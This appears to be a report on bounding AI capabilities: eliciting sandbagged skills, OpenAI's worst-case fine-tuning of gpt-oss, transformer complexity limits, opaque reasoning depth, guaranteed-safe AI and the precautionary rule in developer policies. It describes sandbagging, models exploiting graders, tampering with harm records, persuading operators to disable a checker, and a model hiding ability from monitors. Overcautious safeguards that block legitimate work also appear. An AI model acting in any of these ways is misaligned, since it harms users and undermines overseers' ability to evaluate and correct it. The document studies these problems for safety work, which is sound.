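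Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, were less effective. They raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their hidden ability, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without giving any examples. This recovered most of the hidden coding skill but worked less well in math, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at math and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

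In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for eliciting hidden skills from models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal the skills, but *activation steering*, which changes a network's internal values while it runs, could not. The 2026 paper chose those changes differently, and steering then matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. A better technique can therefore overturn a finding that steering fails, just as it can overturn a finding that a model can't do a task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) called fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach.

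*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may raise a model's score by creating a new skill rather than revealing one the model already had. In that case, the score may be higher than users could reach with prompts alone. That error is on the safe side, since an upper bound is allowed to be too high. If the developer publishes the model, users can do the same training, so whether the skill was hidden or new makes no difference to safety.

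### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI published the parameters of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, so they had an advantage over most attackers in skill and software.

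They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Testing only the ordinary version would not have shown how much the model knew.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. They compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

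For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by no more than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Other methods, such as training on successful solutions or choosing the best of several actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points.

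Repeated attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on professional challenges to 75 percent. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area. These tests are much better evidence than a test of the ordinary version, because the testers did what a capable attacker would do. But any error in OpenAI's assessment of o3 would also affect the comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, because their training sets were fairly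 small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolding was simple.

The large gains from scaffolding in 2026 make that last limitation more serious, because anyone who has downloaded the model can add newer scaffolding to it.

Attackers could also restore biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the training data. Wallace and colleagues found some evidence that this wouldn't bring quick gains. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

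### Systems that are better than their graders

Fine-tuning gives testers a large advantage over people who can only write prompts. Redwood Research sets out what must be true for it to remove underperformance, whether the cause is a trained reluctance to do dangerous tasks or a habit of imitating human limitations. The argument has three premises:

1. **Coverage.** If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
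2. **Signal.** Underperformance earns a worse score during training.
3. **Removal.** Training eliminates behavior that earns a worse score, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

Underperformance can plausibly be removed because it often follows a simple rule, such as refusing, and a few examples can be enough to undo a simple rule. Experiments with password-locked models support this. The argument also applies to a model that underperforms deliberately, if all three premises hold.

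Coverage can fail by chance when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one. That task has a 50 percent chance of landing in the test set and being left out of training. More tasks would help, but dangerous tasks are expensive to write. Developers may also make the training tasks different from the test tasks so that training doesn't simply teach the skill they want to measure. But the tasks can be too different. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject where the model had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

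The signal depends on people or programs that can recognize better work. A model trained on examples learns to work at the level of those examples, as happened with the ones from Llama 7B. If people grade the model's answers instead, a grader who can't tell a brilliant plan from a plausible one gives both the same reward. Training may then teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes rather than do better work.

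Redwood Research expects people to compensate for a while, since a person can spend a week checking something that an AI system produced in five minutes. This stops working once the system is far ahead of its graders or has some ability that people lack.

Coverage weakens for the same systems, because people can't write training tasks that require a strategy they haven't thought of. AI systems already work differently from people. In one set of research tasks that Redwood Research cites, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts might have lost a habit that worked well for it.

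Automatic checks help with part of this. In a capture-the-flag exercise, finding the hidden string proves success no matter how little the grader knows, so the signal can remain reliable even for a superhuman hacker. Persuasion and research strategy have no comparable check. Even a perfect check can't reward a strategy that the model never tries in training. The locked model, for example, almost never gave correct math answers, so they could rarely be rewarded.

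Fine-tuning may also not work for some abilities. Redwood Research describes a system that learns on the job for a month, using a general ability to learn that it acquired over shorter periods. Developers may have no workable way to train on tasks that long, so they couldn't train away underperformance on them.

Experiments with password-locked models can't show whether elicitation works beyond human ability. Researchers can only check that a method recovers a skill up to a level they have already seen, because they need to know the right answer to compare the model's answer with it.

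## Capability limits derived from how an AI system is built

An engineer can work out a robot's top speed from the design of its motor, without watching the robot run. A similar limit derived from an AI system's design would cover strategies that no tester has thought of and skills that no known prompt brings out. Computer scientists have proved some limits of this kind for the type of network behind today's language models.

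### One pass through a transformer

These networks are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer processes every token of the text at the same time, and one *pass* through the stack produces one new token. A longer text increases the amount of parallel computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The circuits are built from *threshold gates*, each of which checks whether at least a set number of its yes-or-no inputs are yes. A circuit's *depth* is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. They assumed that a transformer reading $n$ tokens stores each number with roughly $\log n$ bits. They proved that circuits of a fixed depth can then reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass, with a number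 of gates that grows only polynomially in $n$. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

The circuits can compute everything the transformer can, and possibly more. The theorem covers every input and every setting of the network's parameters, so it holds for any prompt and after any retraining.

One task the theorem may rule out is giving the final order of five cups after a list of $n$ instructions that each rearrange them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that researchers widely believe this kind of problem lies outside TC⁰. If it does, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal derive similar limits for solving systems of linear equations and for planning. These limits also depend on unproven conjectures.

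These limits concern perfect answers on arbitrarily long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small. Even a very large $n$ can count as small in this sense. A network could combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that each extra layer doubles the length of list it can handle. Thirty such layers could in principle handle $2^{30}$, or about a billion, instructions. The limit is probably sound, but it doesn't rule out anything an attacker would want.

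### Writing out the steps

A model can also avoid the limit by writing down its intermediate results, which are called a *chain of thought*. It writes the order of the cups after the first instruction, reads that back, applies the second instruction, and so on down the list. Each pass then handles only one instruction.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing $t$ intermediate tokens, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ the set that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can solve in about $t$ steps. Then

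$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2),$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left half requires a slight generalization of the standard transformer design.

If the number of intermediate tokens grows only as $\log n$, the model gains little. A number proportional to $n$ is enough for the cups problem. If the number can grow as any polynomial in $n$, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no cap on the number, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. The over-approximation then includes every computer program, so the bound rules nothing out.

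### Reasoning that leaves no readable text

The same results suggest that a transformer has to do its longest reasoning in text, where people can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. Its measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable piece of text and the next.

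Calculating a network's depth involves breaking the network into operations with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since two pairs can be added at once, and adding $k$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ rounds. In a small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output, the first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second layer also has to add four numbers, so it contributes 4. The output contributes 3, for a total depth of 9.

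Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so the method is sound without the shallowest circuit, which is usually impractical to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds a bound in seconds, whereas working one out by hand can take hours. The program's bounds are about 28 percent higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

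Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token in each layer and a text of $S$ tokens, they get a depth of roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, $d = 1{,}152$ and $S = 32{,}768$, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The detailed calculation gives 1,954.

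The measure is most useful for comparing designs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds, passing hidden numbers from one round to the next.

| Model | Bound on depth | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,954 | Sheffield and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand |
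| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | program |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can interpret what passes between rounds | 23,571 | program |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | program |

The first two rows describe the same model and differ because the two groups count operations differently. The last two rows differ by a factor of 26 because of a human judgment about what people can interpret.

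Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000 by their count. They expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double only every three to four years if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. But if a model fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing text, its depth after 1,000 such steps would be 1,000 times that of a single pass.

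The bound is sound as a limit on sequential operations. It rules out a harm only if the harm requires a longer chain of unwritten reasoning than the bound allows, and nobody has worked out how long a chain any serious harm requires. A model may need hardly any reasoning to recite a dangerous procedure from its training data.

The text can also be unreadable in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count garbled text as readable if the model first learned to write by imitating people, because developers can then calculate the depth before training. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models, even though OpenAI's chief scientist puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They don't know the cause, but they think greater depth may have contributed. If a model's depth is low, someone reading its text has reason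 to expect long plans to appear there, but the safety claim then depends on the reader as well as the model.

### Proofs based on a network's parts

All networks of a given shape have the same bound on depth, so the bound can't distinguish harmless ones from dangerous ones. A tighter bound for a particular network has to use that network's parameters.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Running such a network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs proves its accuracy, but a shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, then copies the number that gets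 the most attention.

One proof used a network's structure to show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. This left far fewer cases to check. Other proofs replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
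|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use further approximations based on how the network works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refined way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Use a cruder approximation for one component | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

All of these bounds are sound, but the last is vacuous. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points weaker. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by 25 points.

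Larger networks are harder because errors build up from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K$ the most by which a layer can magnify an error in its input, and $\eta$ the new error that each layer adds. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound after 20 layers is $0.01 \times (2^{20}-1)$, or more than 10,000. In a real network most of these errors may cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without showing why. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs.

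Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful bound, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete.

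People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs from a *crosscoder*, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal signals into simpler features. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds within single layers of one type, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

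These proofs show that a network is good at something, but an inability argument needs a proof of the opposite. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any formally defined score, so a developer could in principle use it to prove a minimum failure rate on a dangerous task. But the proof would cover only the average over a fixed set of inputs, and an attacker would pick the inputs on which the model does best.

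One response to the buildup of errors is to estimate their typical effect instead of assuming the worst. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this by calculating the average and spread of a network's internal signals, along with finer statistics, layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. It could eventually help with disasters too rare to appear in tests. But the networks were untrained, with random parameters, and the method produces an estimate rather than a bound.

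### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a complete understanding of a network isn't enough to predict what happens when people or machines act on its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

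The example of the robot in the hall has all three. The world model represents the robot as a point with a maximum speed and includes the position of the wall, the specification is that the robot never touches the wall, and the verifier's proof is one line long.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, before engineers had better theory, collapsed within a decade.

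Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but to over-approximate those effects only "if feasible", so a proof may not hold in the real world. The definition also accepts a weaker guarantee, a risk estimate that approaches a true upper bound with more computation. Such an estimate may still be too low when someone has to act on it.

### A bound on the probability of harm

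A world model can consist of several theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume a list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory predicts future observations and the probability that a given action causes harm. Each starts with a *prior* weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data.

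A cautious decision-maker could keep a shortlist of plausible theories and believe whichever one predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current weight. The shortlist $I^\alpha$ includes a theory if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ for its prior weight. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

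$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, \text{data}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha}\, \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau_i, \text{data})$$

for every action $x$ at every time.

The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's current weight. This quantity starts at $1/P(\tau^*)$ and never increases on average, because the data come from the true theory. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory stays on the shortlist, and the shortlist's highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the true one.

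This bound is sound if its assumptions hold, and it bounds harm itself instead of a proxy task. Its main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with enough prior weight, and nobody knows how much weight that theory has. Suppose the prior halves for each extra bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 100 bits. Then $\alpha$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ for 95 percent confidence. A shortlist that inclusive may well contain a theory that predicts disaster from any untried action.

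Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simple experiment. An agent could choose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an explosion ended the game if a reward exceeded a threshold. With 1,024 theories of equal prior weight, 95 percent confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the safeguard blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

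The data must also include information about harm. The theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes someone to record harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so an agent could avoid the appearance of harm by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues reply that a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories on the shortlist, so the safeguard could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory treats tampering as harmful.

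This approach leaves several practical problems open. A complete theory of the world would be too large to calculate with, and estimating the weights will probably require neural networks. Those networks will make mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

### Broad world models and narrow uses

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a world model broad enough to be sound would be either impossible to build or too loose to use. For example, the world model for a general-purpose assistant has to include the people who read the assistant's answers. A model that allows readers to do anything people can do is sound, but no assistant could pass under it, because it allows someone to read a cake recipe and then build a biological weapon. To exclude that outcome, the modeler would have to show that the recipe gives no real help, which is the same judgment an inability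 argument depends on.

Learning the world model from data doesn't remove the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a computer can formally analyze, and cites existing methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from its environment. But such measurements, like recordings of a robot, can't establish the maximum error.

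Supporters can reply that a narrow use doesn't require a model of the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that harm can sometimes be defined for a specific context. Bengio and colleagues would check each proposed action as it comes up, since proving that one answer is safe should be easier than proving that the answer to every possible question is safe.

This reply works best when an AI system can act only through a few well-understood controls. Suppose the system proposes settings for a power grid, and a separate program uses conservative equations for the grid to reject any setting that could overload a line. Overloading a line is a harm that matters, and the bound that excludes it is as sound as the equations and the assumed limits on demand and equipment failures. The bound holds however capable the AI system is, but only while the system has no other way to affect the grid.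 If the system can also send messages to the grid's operators, it might persuade them to switch off the checking program, which the equations don't cover.

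## Acting on a capability that cannot be ruled out

A general-purpose assistant can affect the world in far more ways than a system that only proposes settings for a power grid, so its developer has to ask what the assistant can do. Neither tests nor proofs can yet put a useful upper limit on its abilities, but the developer still has to choose safeguards before release. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes chosen safeguards by assuming that a system has a dangerous ability because they couldn't rule it out.

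### The precautionary rule

Let $c$ be a system's true ability at some dangerous task, and $T$ the level at which the system needs strong safeguards. Tests show that $c$ is at least $L$. The developer may also have an argument that $c$ is at most $U$; without one, $U$ is infinite.

| Evidence | Safeguards if the developer waits for proof of ability | Safeguards under the precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
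| $L \ge T$, so the system has crossed the threshold | yes | yes |
| $U < T$, so the system is below the threshold | no | no |
| $L < T \le U$, so the evidence doesn't settle it | no | yes |

Under the *precautionary rule*, a developer who can't show that $U < T$ treats the system as if it had crossed the threshold. Every system that escapes the strong safeguards then satisfies

$$c \le U < T.$$

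The only possible mistake is to add protections that the system didn't need. The developer doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous, just as the engineer who drew the 6-meter disc didn't have to prove that the robot would drive straight at the wall.

The guarantee disappears if $U$ is only the best test score plus a margin.

Classifying a system correctly doesn't make it safe unless the safeguards work and suit the system's actual ability. Filters that stop a beginner from copying a known weapon may not stop a team that is using the system in place of a top specialist. A developer who assumes as a precaution that a system has crossed one threshold therefore still needs an upper bound on its ability that falls below the next threshold, or else needs the next level of safeguards too.

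Anthropic first applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include stronger security and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic still relied on claims about what a model could not do when it ruled out the need for Level 4 and when it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker Level 2.

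### What precaution costs

Suppose a system has crossed the threshold with probability $p$. Safeguards would prevent an expected harm $H$ if it has, and they cost $C$ either way. They are worth having if

$$pH > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > C/H.$$

If the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $10 million, they are worth it once $p$, the probability that the model has the capability, exceeds 0.1 percent. Few developers could honestly claim to be more than 99.9 percent sure that a leading model lacks the capability, so precaution is easy to justify. If the only adequate safeguard is a halt that costs $1 billion, $p$ has to exceed 10 percent, and the developer needs to estimate it. The precautionary rule therefore approximates this calculation well only when safeguards cost far less than the harm they would prevent.

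Precautions take computing power and time, and some of the amounts are public. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring its strongest models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic, by contrast, said that August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

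These precautions also inconvenience users. The writer Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handed an absurdly broad range of biology questions to an older model. OpenAI warned that its extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defending computers against attack.

### From one model to every model

OpenAI extended the rule in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). The company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the release of a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

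Planning this way helps in practice because safeguards take months to build, and test results for a new model arrive just before its release. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, two months after the announcement. In September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. A plan that covered only High would have been too weak for Astra, though it had looked cautious nine months earlier.

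When a precaution covers every new model, the label "High" also no longer distinguishes a model that could give an attacker serious help from one that is simply new. This is the same problem as with the vacuous bound. A developer who always sets $U$ to infinity never misclassifies a dangerous system as safe, but learns nothing about any particular system. The developer also has less reason to pay for careful tests whose results won't change the decision.

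Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 to give less weight to yes-or-no thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that consider its models' abilities and safeguards together. The company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

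Treating a model as having a capability that cannot be ruled out makes sense if knowing whether the model has it would not change the safeguards. But outsiders then find it harder to judge how far past the threshold the model is, and therefore how close it is to the next one.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Precaution is harder to apply when a company's own research is at stake. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that in one setup the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work.

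METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgment therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR is an independent organization that tests AI systems. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that the model could not do the job, up to 17 percent of the whole staff might disagree, at 95 percent confidence:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

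That would only bound what the staff believe. It would not bound what the model can do, since all of them could be wrong.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal in their first answers. Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about groupthink and professional pressure. He did not expect the model to be dangerous, but thought the evidence was flimsy.

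Ryan Greenblatt had criticized the evidence for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, on similar grounds. Anthropic counted that model as below the threshold if most of the surveyed employees thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it sped up their work less than threefold. If seven people in a group of 16 had said the model could do the job, Anthropic could still have counted it as below the threshold. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of the staff said so, that would be substantial evidence that it could.

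Greenblatt nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.5, relying on evidence from elsewhere and on the assumption that the model was not a big jump from its predecessors. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but such reasoning fails for the first model that is a big jump, which is the model the threshold is meant to detect.

Greenblatt also thought it would be reasonable for a company to say openly that it could no longer evaluate some abilities well and was making its best guess. Under the precautionary rule, a company that said this would also have to apply the safeguards.

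### The Claude system cards of 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic follows the precautionary rule for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where 0.80 counts as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts average 0.221. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, and "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had.

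Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, though it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". It cited the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who tested the model rated it as helpful as a world-leading specialist, and the biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4.

In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams planned a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using language models. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise that the generalists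 had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The result is worrying because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, but five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Anthropic then restricted access to advanced biology research in the publicly available version, Fable 5.1, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. It had made the same choice for Mythos 5 in June 2026, when its judgment about biology was also less certain than before. The safeguards are therefore more cautious than the official classification. This is good for safety, but readers can't infer the safeguards from the classification, or vice versa.

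Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model was below CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Without a cutoff set beforehand, nobody can tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

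Mowshowitz disputed a different judgment, that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had given two reasons: it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress due to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. If the mark is still 2, then

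$$1.9 < 2 \le 3,$$

which is the unsettled case in the first table. A developer who acts on its best estimate would say that the company is just below the mark. A developer who follows the precautionary rule would treat the mark as crossed. Anthropic's second reason might still count against the larger claim that the model can automate research, but it doesn't bring the upper estimate below 2.

### When a second test is more reassuring

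Developers often run a simple test first, then a more realistic one if the first gives a concerning result. This resembles abstraction refinement, in which each new model still contains every behavior of the real system, so the last model is as reliable as the first for showing that the system is safe. A second test of an AI system lacks that guarantee. Its result may be more reassuring because the test is more accurate, or because the testers used worse prompts, chose harder tasks or gave the AI less time.

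Suppose, for illustration, that each test raises an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous systems and 30 percent of harmless ones, independently of the other tests. Suppose also that the developer clears a system as soon as one test raises no alarm.

| Tests available | Dangerous systems cleared | Harmless systems still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
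| 5 | 41% | 0.2% |

Follow-up tests are attractive because they remove almost every false alarm, as the last column shows. But each new test also gives a dangerous system another chance to pass. If each of $k$ tests detects a dangerous system with probability $s$, the chance of clearing that system is $1 - s^k$. This stays at zero only when $s = 1$, and a sound coarse model is equivalent to a test with $s = 1$.

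The developer could instead require a reassuring result on every test. Three tests would then clear only 0.1 percent of dangerous systems, but would also fail to clear 66 percent of harmless ones. The 0.1 percent figure assumes that the tests fail independently, but if the model is hiding its ability, it may do so on all three. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

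OpenAI's follow-up work on Astra is a better example for others. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark about exploiting known software flaws. This could have been a false alarm, since the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then tested Astra on well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

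This was closer to refinement than an ordinary second test because OpenAI had a specific reason to think the alarm might be false and changed the test so that reason no longer applied. It had also applied its strictest safeguards to Astra from August, when it knew only that the model "may" be at that level, so those safeguards were in place while testing continued. A reassuring result on the new test would still not have proved the alarm false, because twenty flaws are a small sample and they might have been harder than the original ones.

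Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 can run a manipulation campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but an inconclusive result doesn't rule the ability out, so under the precautionary rule it has the same consequence as an alarm.

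### What a developer can fix in advance

A developer who decides what a result means after seeing it will find it easier to explain away bad news than good news. The simplest remedy is to write down before testing which scores would count as crossing the threshold and which would clear the model, and to commit to treating any score in between as a crossing. This would also answer Mowshowitz's question about the biology tests.

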